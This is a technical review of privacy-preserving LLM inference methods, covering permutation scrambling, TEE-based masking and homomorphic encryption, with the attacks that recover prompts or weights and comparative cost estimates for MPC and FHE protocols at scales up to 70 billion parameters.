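Scrambling reorders a vector's entries but leaves their values unchanged, so an attacker may not need to try every possible order. LLaMA2-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, which gives far too many orders to try. Suppose a public model represents "cat" as (0.3, −1.2, 0.8). A host that receives (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) can sort the entries, compare them with the sorted entries for every token in the vocabulary, and find "cat".

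*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) therefore concludes that STIP is insecure for open-source models. Yuan and colleagues assume that the weights are secret. But the two services that motivated their design, a campus chatbot and a car assistant, both use fine-tuned versions of open models, whose token vectors may still be close to the public ones.

STIP has a mathematical bound on leakage, but it is much weaker than the guarantee encryption provides. On average, the scrambled vectors are no more correlated with the originals than a single random weighted sum of each vector's entries. Such a sum, with enough digits, can still distinguish all 32,000 of the model's tokens.

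The host could also register as a user and receive the same secret order as other users. Yuan and colleagues suggest running several differently scrambled copies of the model, or even one for each user. With one copy per user, the host would lose the savings from batching. The developer must also hide the orders from the host, so STIP cannot protect prompts from a company that hosts its own model.

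Other systems have the client compute the non-linear functions itself, which is tens of times faster than keeping everything secret-shared. They put the values in a new random order each time to stop the client from working out the weights.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that shuffling the activations does not keep a client from recovering the model's weights. If two inputs produce almost the same activations, the client can align the shuffled lists by matching the closest values. With enough aligned lists, it can solve for the weights. For GPT-2, this took just under 50,000 queries and an estimated cost of less than a dollar. The recovered copy had a perplexity of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original, and at most six minutes of further training reduced it to 21.15.

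The attack recovers weights, not prompts. Li and colleagues tested it on only two small models and expect it to be less accurate on larger ones. Still, it shows that an enormous number of possible orders is little evidence that a shuffle is secure.

### Masks made inside trusted hardware

Some hybrid systems keep the readable prompt in a TEE and send disguised vectors to an ordinary GPU. Talaria, built by Huang and colleagues, divides each layer this way. A confidential virtual machine computes softmax and the normalisations, stores the KV cache and chooses the tokens. The host's GPU multiplies by the weights, which never enter the virtual machine.

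The virtual machine adds a random mask $M$ to its vectors $E$ before sending them to the GPU. The GPU returns $(E+M)W=EW+MW$, and the virtual machine has to subtract $MW$ without knowing $W$. It can do this because each mask is a secret combination of fixed vectors that the host has already multiplied by $W$.

Using the weight matrix from the STIP example, let the fixed vector be (3, 1). The host multiplies this vector by the weights in advance and gets (6, 17). To hide (2, 7), the virtual machine picks the secret number 10, adds 10 × (3, 1) = (30, 10) and sends (32, 17). The GPU returns (83, 213). The virtual machine subtracts 10 × (6, 17) and gets (23, 43), the correct answer.

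The host can still learn something about the hidden vector. Every mask in this example is a multiple of (3, 1), so the host can cancel it by subtracting three times the second entry from the first. This gives 32 − 51 = −19, the same as 2 − 21 for the hidden vector. Talaria uses many fixed vectors, but always fewer than the number of entries in each of the model's vectors, because otherwise the client's side could calculate $W$. One of the paper's privacy theorems assumes an independent mask for every entry, which the deployed version does not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and test its effect with attacks. On average, an attacker recovered 97.56 per cent of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34 per cent with Talaria.

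*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini et al., 2026) describes an attack on hybrids that prepare noise in advance and reuse it. The attack recovered one layer's secrets from a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, and it also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. Talaria draws new secret numbers for each token but reuses the fixed vectors.

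Talaria's answers were identical to those of the unprotected model. With up to 32 clients, it responded faster than a design that gives each client a full copy of the model in a confidential virtual machine. But it cannot combine different clients' prompts in one prefill batch, and the data makes about four trips to the GPU in every layer, or about 144 per token for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

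*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CMIF, a system that avoids these trips. A TEE on the client's side uses differential privacy to replace sensitive words with similar ones, then converts the text to vectors. The host runs the remaining layers without returning to the TEE. Compared with the same division of work without protection, the protection added 0.72 seconds (29 per cent) for Llama2-7B and 0.74 seconds (38 per cent) for Llama3-8B. Choosing the replacement words took less than 1 per cent of the time, but the replacements lowered a small model's accuracy on film reviews from 90.5 to 84.5 per cent at $\varepsilon=3$.

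### Encrypting only the matrix products

*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the masks with homomorphic encryption. The GPU multiplies encrypted vectors by the weights, while a TEE on the main processor computes the non-linear functions and manages the KV cache. The TEE also removes the need for bootstrapping, because it can decrypt a ciphertext that can't support further computation and encrypt the numbers again. A version called Bifrost+ processes the whole prompt inside the TEE and uses homomorphic encryption only for decoding.

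These changes remove much of the work that makes homomorphic encryption slow. Bifrost+ produced the first token 14.6 to 45.8 times sooner than other encrypted systems with GPT-2, and 15.3 to 53.4 times sooner with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Chen and colleagues estimated the time for Llama-3-8B without running the full model. They projected 283 seconds for Bifrost, about a tenth of the projected time for Euston, another encrypted system.

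A confidential GPU runs models of this size at nearly normal speed, and both designs put the readable prompt inside a TEE. If an attacker breaks into Bifrost's processor, the encryption on the GPU will not protect the prompt. Bifrost takes minutes longer, but the client no longer has to trust the GPU, its memory or its driver software.

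## The protocols on equal terms and at the size of production models

Most of the times given so far for cryptographic protocols come from the protocols' own designers, who chose the machines, the network and what to count. BumbleBee took 209 seconds to classify a 128-token text with BERT-base, PUMA took 33.9 and TurboFHE 24.6. But BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, PUMA needs a third server and TurboFHE used an A100 GPU, so these figures do not show which protocol is most efficient.

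Two studies from 2026 try to make the results comparable. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh ran three methods on the same hardware. Das and colleagues checked which published results can be compared fairly, then estimated the resources the methods would need with much larger models.

### Three methods on the same machines

Huang, Maeng and Suh compared fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) with two kinds of secure multi-party computation (MPC). Both kinds split every number between two servers that must not collude, and they differ mainly in how they compute non-linear functions. Conversion-based MPC turns the shares of a number into shares of its bits, works on the bits and converts the result back, which takes many rounds of communication. Key-based MPC uses function secret sharing, as SIGMA does. It needs fewer rounds, but every query uses up a large set of keys prepared in advance.

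The BERT-base comparison used an improved version of CrypTen for conversion-based MPC, SIGMA for key-based MPC and NEXUS for FHE. Each machine had the same Intel processor, 512 GB of main memory and one A6000 GPU.

Several of the results were calculated rather than measured. For MPC, Huang, Maeng and Suh ran both parties on one machine, counted the rounds and the data exchanged, and calculated how long these would take on five networks. For FHE, the largest matrix product in BERT-base did not fit in the GPU's memory, so they timed a smaller one and scaled the result up, which makes the FHE time for BERT-base an estimate. They measured the FHE time for BERT-Tiny, which has only two layers, directly at 4.0 seconds.

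The table gives the time in seconds for one BERT-base query of 128 tokens. "Total" includes the offline phase, in which the parties receive their keys or other random material.

| Network | Conversion-based, online | Conversion-based, total | Key-based, online | Key-based, total | FHE (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: 0.02 ms round trip, 1 GB/s | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| Long-distance: 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
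| Slow long-distance: 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |

Key-based MPC has the shortest online time on all three networks. When preparation time is included, conversion-based MPC is fastest on the local network, key-based MPC on the long-distance one and FHE on the slow one.

All the protocols in the table are far slower than unencrypted inference. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, timed unencrypted BERT-base at 9 ms on an A100. The online times in the table are roughly 250 to 26,000 times as long.

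The comparison runs the methods on equal hardware, but they do not require equal trust. FHE needs only one host, while both kinds of MPC need two operators who never combine their data. Two servers run by the same company in the same building would hardly be independent, so Huang, Maeng and Suh treat the long-distance results as realistic and the local results as a best case.

### Waiting for 2,500 round trips

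The local network and the faster long-distance one have the same bandwidth, so calculating and sending the data take equally long on both. Only the wait for each message differs. Dividing the extra time by the extra delay per round trip gives the number of round trips that conversion-based MPC has to make one after another:

$$\frac{186-8.2}{0.070-0.00002}\approx 2{,}540.$$

That is about 210 round trips for each of BERT-base's 12 layers. On the long-distance network, the parties spend 178 of the 186 seconds waiting for messages to arrive, so a query would take about three minutes even if the calculations took no time. On the local network, the same round trips take 0.05 seconds in total.

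The same calculation for key-based MPC gives about 450 round trips, which take 32 of its 34 seconds online.

One can similarly estimate the amount of data by comparing times on the two long-distance networks. A gigabyte takes 1 second to send at 1 GB per second and 14.3 seconds at 70 MB per second, so each gigabyte takes 13.3 seconds longer on the slower link. Key-based MPC takes 246 seconds longer in total on that link, which implies about 18.5 GB. Its online phase takes only 13 seconds longer, which implies about 1 GB. The other 17.5 GB must be almost entirely keys. Ma and colleagues, who used SIGMA as the baseline for FuseFSS, measured 18.1 GB of keys for the same model and text length.

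By these figures, conversion-based MPC is faster than FHE at a bandwidth of 1 GB per second only when a round trip takes less than about 55 ms.

### What changes with 128 queries

Parties that process many queries together can send the messages for all of them in the same rounds. Processing 128 queries together instead of one raised the throughput of conversion-based MPC 51-fold on a long-distance link of 50 GB per second. The throughput of key-based MPC rose 25-fold in the online phase, but only 6.4-fold with preparation included, because every query still needs its own keys. Huang, Maeng and Suh ran FHE on one query at a time because a single query already fills the GPU's memory.

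On the long-distance network with 1 GB per second, batching reverses the order of the two kinds of MPC:

| Method | One query alone | Average per query in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion-based, total | 187 s | 7.1 s |
| Key-based, total | 55 s | 24 s |
| Key-based, online only | 34 s | 2.3 s |
| FHE | 149 s | not batched |

Key-based MPC is more than three times as fast as conversion-based MPC for a single query, but it takes more than three times as long for a batch unless the keys are already in place. Individual users gain nothing from batching, because nobody gets an answer until the whole batch finishes, which takes about 15 minutes with conversion-based MPC.

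A busy service can run out of stored keys. Huang, Maeng and Suh simulated a series of jobs on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, over the slow network. While the stored keys lasted, the servers handled about 6 images per second. Once the keys ran out, the rate fell to 0.4, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds. A service can therefore report a short online time only if queries arrive more slowly than it can prepare keys for them.

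### Energy, memory and money

FHE used the most energy in almost every setting because it keeps a GPU fully occupied for a long time. A busy A6000 draws 250 watts, so it uses about 37,000 joules in 149 seconds. An M4 Max needs less than half that energy to answer a query with Qwen3-8B, a model about 70 times the size of BERT-base.

Conversion-based MPC used the least energy, though with the smaller models, processors waiting for messages consumed up to nearly half of it. These totals exclude the energy used by the internet links, which Huang, Maeng and Suh put at about 850 joules per gigabyte. At that rate, sending 18.5 GB for a key-based query would add about 16,000 joules.

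Memory limits the methods in different ways. Conversion-based MPC needed 4 GB of GPU memory and less than 1 GB of main memory for BERT-base. Key-based MPC needed 18.9 GB of main memory, mostly for keys. Reading the keys from a slow disk instead would raise the online delay for one query by 47 per cent. FHE would need up to 112 GB of GPU memory. If the GPU had to fetch the data that did not fit from main memory, the largest matrix product could make BERT-base 30 times slower.

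Huang, Maeng and Suh calculated prices using the rates of Amazon's cloud service, which were about a tenth of a cent per second for a machine with one GPU and 2 cents per gigabyte sent over the fastest links. At these rates, 149 seconds of FHE costs 15 cents. The data for a key-based query costs 37 cents, excluding any charge for the machines or the connection. A conversion-based query sends roughly 4 GB, which costs about 8 cents. Nine milliseconds of plain inference would cost about a thousandth of a cent.

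A faster connection shortens the wait for MPC but doesn't make it cheaper, because the provider charges mainly by the gigabyte. An organisation that wants the shortest online delay and can store the keys would choose key-based MPC. One that pays for data and electricity would probably choose conversion-based MPC. FHE suits a client that has a slow connection or cannot find two independent operators.

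Newer FHE software has changed part of this ranking. Jayashankar and colleagues' system, Cerium, ran encrypted BERT-base in 66.1 seconds on one A100, 28.3 seconds on one B200 and 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. On one B200, FHE is slightly faster than key-based MPC over a long-distance link, which takes 34 seconds online, although the B200 is much more powerful than the A6000s used for MPC. MPC still has higher throughput when there are many queries at once. Eight B200s running Cerium can process about 0.11 queries per second, while two A6000s running key-based MPC over the fastest long-distance link reached 0.75, or 0.17 when preparation is included.

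Hardware progress will probably favour FHE, because processors have improved much faster than long-distance networks, whose delay has a physical minimum. Huang, Maeng and Suh calculated the effect of making computation 100 times faster relative to communication. In batches, FHE would still struggle to match the online phase of key-based MPC, but key-based MPC with preparation included would quickly become the slowest of the three.

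### One comparable pair out of 1,891

Testing every protocol on the same hardware takes a long time, and Huang, Maeng and Suh covered only four small models. The alternative is to compare results developers have already published. Das and colleagues checked how often such comparisons are possible among 62 systems from 2022 to 2026, nearly all based on MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. They excluded systems that rely only on trusted hardware.

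For each system, they recorded what its developers had measured and under what assumptions. They then took every possible pair, 1,891 in all, and checked eight conditions:

- both systems protect the same things, such as the prompt alone or the prompt and the weights
- they assume the same kind of adversary and the same parties
- they run the same kind of model
- they change the model to the same degree
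- they count the same costs, for example only the online phase
- they treat batching in the same way
- they use similar networks
- both papers report enough detail, including delay, data sent and rounds

Only one pair met all eight conditions. Another 92 had no known conflict, but for each of them at least one paper left out information needed for the comparison. The remaining 1,798 pairs conflicted on at least one condition.

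BOLT and BumbleBee are among the 92. Researchers often compare them, and both run BERT-base with two parties and similar approximations. But BOLT does not state whether its figures are averages over a batch, and BumbleBee gives the number of rounds only for separate parts of the computation.

The figure of one pair in 1,891 overstates how careless the research is. In 1,422 pairs, the systems assume different adversaries or parties, and more careful reporting would not make a two-party protocol equivalent to one with a trusted dealer. The systems run comparable models in only 395 pairs. Still, poor reporting is common. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 62 papers gave everything a reader would need for a clean comparison of delay.

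Only NEXUS and Euston, another FHE system, are comparable, because the Euston paper reimplements NEXUS to compare the two. But the two papers differ on whether the total time includes the client's preparation.

Euston also lets the host recover the client's private input, as *Breaking Euston* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) showed. The client hides its input matrix $A$ by subtracting a random matrix $R$, and the host needs an encrypted copy of $R$ to correct for this later. To send less data, the client splits $R$ into fixed patterns, each with its own strength. It encrypts only the strengths and sends the patterns unencrypted. For a 128-token text on BERT-base, this reduces the number of encrypted values from 98,304 to 128.

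The host can then measure how strongly each pattern appears in the masked input $A-R$. Real text hardly resembles a random pattern, so nearly all of what the host finds comes from the mask, which the host can then remove. The expected error is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of each token's vector. For BERT-base, $n$ is 768 and the bound is 3.6 per cent. Zhao and Wang measured the same error on three sets of texts. The only two systems whose published costs are directly comparable therefore do not offer the same privacy.

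### What a reported speedup consists of

Das and colleagues also asked why each system was faster or better than the one its developers compared it with. A better protocol contributed to the improvement in 49 of the 62 papers and was the main reason in 22. A different or altered model was the main reason in 17. Others relied mainly on weaker security assumptions, different hardware or improvements to a single component, or had no single main reason.

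A better protocol was not the only change in any of the 62. DegreeSpar's speedup, for example, comes from a combination of simpler approximations, fewer tokens and smaller feed-forward blocks. Another protocol that adopted only one of these changes would not get the same speedup.

The classification involves considerable judgement. Das and colleagues had a language model reread the papers without seeing their labels, and it agreed on the main reason for the improvement in only 37 of 62 cases, so the exact split between causes is uncertain. The broader finding is firmer. Even when Das and colleagues treated all missing information as matching, only 93 pairs of systems became comparable, and only two of the reported speedups had a baseline that met every condition.

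New measurements avoid the problem of missing details. *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) checked whether earlier systems' results were reproducible and reran representative systems under standard conditions. According to Das and colleagues, the paper catalogued 61 systems and included long-distance networks in its tests. It is meant as a guide to choosing a protocol for a given setting, since each protocol trades off computation, communication and accuracy differently.

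### Estimating the cost at 70 billion parameters

Most of the evidence concerns small models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of how customers can check what a model provider does, notes that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at the size of BERT. The largest model in the audit to run under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when SIGMA ran Llama2-13B. No later system in the audit has exceeded that size without qualification. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture of experts that uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token, and FLUTE ran a 70-billion-parameter model with only part of it encrypted. Amazon's Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, is 85 times as large as Llama2-13B.

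To estimate the cost of closing this gap, Das and colleagues assumed that it follows a power law,

$$\text{cost}\propto P^{\beta},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. If $\beta$ is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much. SIGMA's developers had tested several sizes, so Das and colleagues could fit $\beta$ to the measurements. For the keys it came to 0.72. The keys for 13 billion parameters take up 419 GB, so for 70 billion the estimate is

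$$419\ \text{GB}\times\left(\frac{70}{13}\right)^{0.72}\approx 1.4\ \text{TB}.$$

For the other systems, they had a single measurement with a large model and scaled its time in proportion to size. PUMA's 164 seconds per token at 7 billion parameters thus becomes 1,640 seconds, or 27 minutes, at 70 billion. All the estimates are for one generated token:

| System | Measured (7–13 billion) | Estimate for 70 billion | Estimate for 405 billion |
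|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online only | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| SIGMA, size of keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA, three servers | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS (FHE), average over 32 queries | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS (FHE), one query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

A plain 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 140 GB. Two H100s can read that in about 21 ms, which is the minimum time to generate a token. The protocols take longer than this by a factor that ranges from about 5,500 for SIGMA's online phase to almost 700,000 for a single query with NEXUS.

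SIGMA's short online time again excludes most of the work. Delivering 1.4 TB of keys over the 9.4-gigabit-per-second network used in its tests would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online phase. A 100-token answer would use up 140 TB of keys.

The data exchanged during the computation also limits all the MPC systems. Das and colleagues estimate 18 to 58 GB per token at this size. Sending that much over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors are.

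### How far to trust the estimates

Das and colleagues checked the SIGMA fit by fitting the curve to the three smaller models and predicting the result for 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 7.7 per cent for time and 5.3 per cent for keys. But 70 billion is more than five times the largest size measured, and online time seems to rise faster among the larger models. The estimates for SIGMA's online time imply a $\beta$ of about 0.69, while its measurements at 7 and 13 billion parameters give 0.79. At the steeper rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 140 seconds instead of 115.

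The estimate for each of the other three systems depends on one starting figure, and sources disagree on it. *From Models to Services* puts PUMA at about 5 minutes per token, which would raise its estimate from 27 minutes to 50. Das and colleagues used the additional time needed to generate a second token, which excludes the time spent reading the prompt. BumbleBee's reported times range from 8 to 14 minutes, and the lower figure would reduce its estimate from 2.3 hours to 1.3. The exponent has an effect of similar size. With $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1.2, PUMA's estimate ranges from 17 to 43 minutes.

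The FHE estimate has the weakest basis. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that the NEXUS figure for an 8-billion-parameter model adds up separate layer times for an input of only eight tokens and omits memory management time. With Cerium, they ran a complete encrypted prefill of 128 tokens on Llama-3-8B in 155 seconds on four A100s, the same number and type of GPU that NEXUS used. That is about a tenth of the 28 minutes estimated for a single NEXUS query, for a prompt 16 times as long. Scaled up in the same way, the Cerium time would be 23 minutes for 70 billion parameters instead of 4 hours, although it covers only reading the prompt, not the later decoding steps.

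Memory could make the true figure much worse than either. The weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 TB when prepared for encrypted computation. Cerium compresses them to 982 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server. At 70 billion parameters, the compressed weights would take up about 8.6 TB, more than four times the 2 TB in the largest machines Jayashankar and colleagues used. The host would have to spread them over several machines or read them from disk, and a curve fitted to smaller models cannot predict how much that would slow the computation. Das and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their results as orders of magnitude.

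The estimates also assume dense models, whereas many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Scaling PUMA's time to all of Ergo's parameters gives about 7 hours per token, but scaling it to the 55 billion that Ergo uses for each token gives 21 minutes. The actual time would depend on how efficiently the protocol hides the choice of expert. SecMoE's running time grew much more slowly than its number of experts, so the time for Ergo may be well below 7 hours.

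Better methods could lower all these estimates. FuseFSS recently shortened SIGMA's online phase by 29 per cent on BERT-base but only 18 per cent on LLaMA-7B. FHE has improved much more, mainly through better GPU software. But even if the 23 minutes derived from Cerium fell tenfold, a 70-billion-parameter model would still need more than two minutes to read a short prompt, about 6,600 times the plain minimum.
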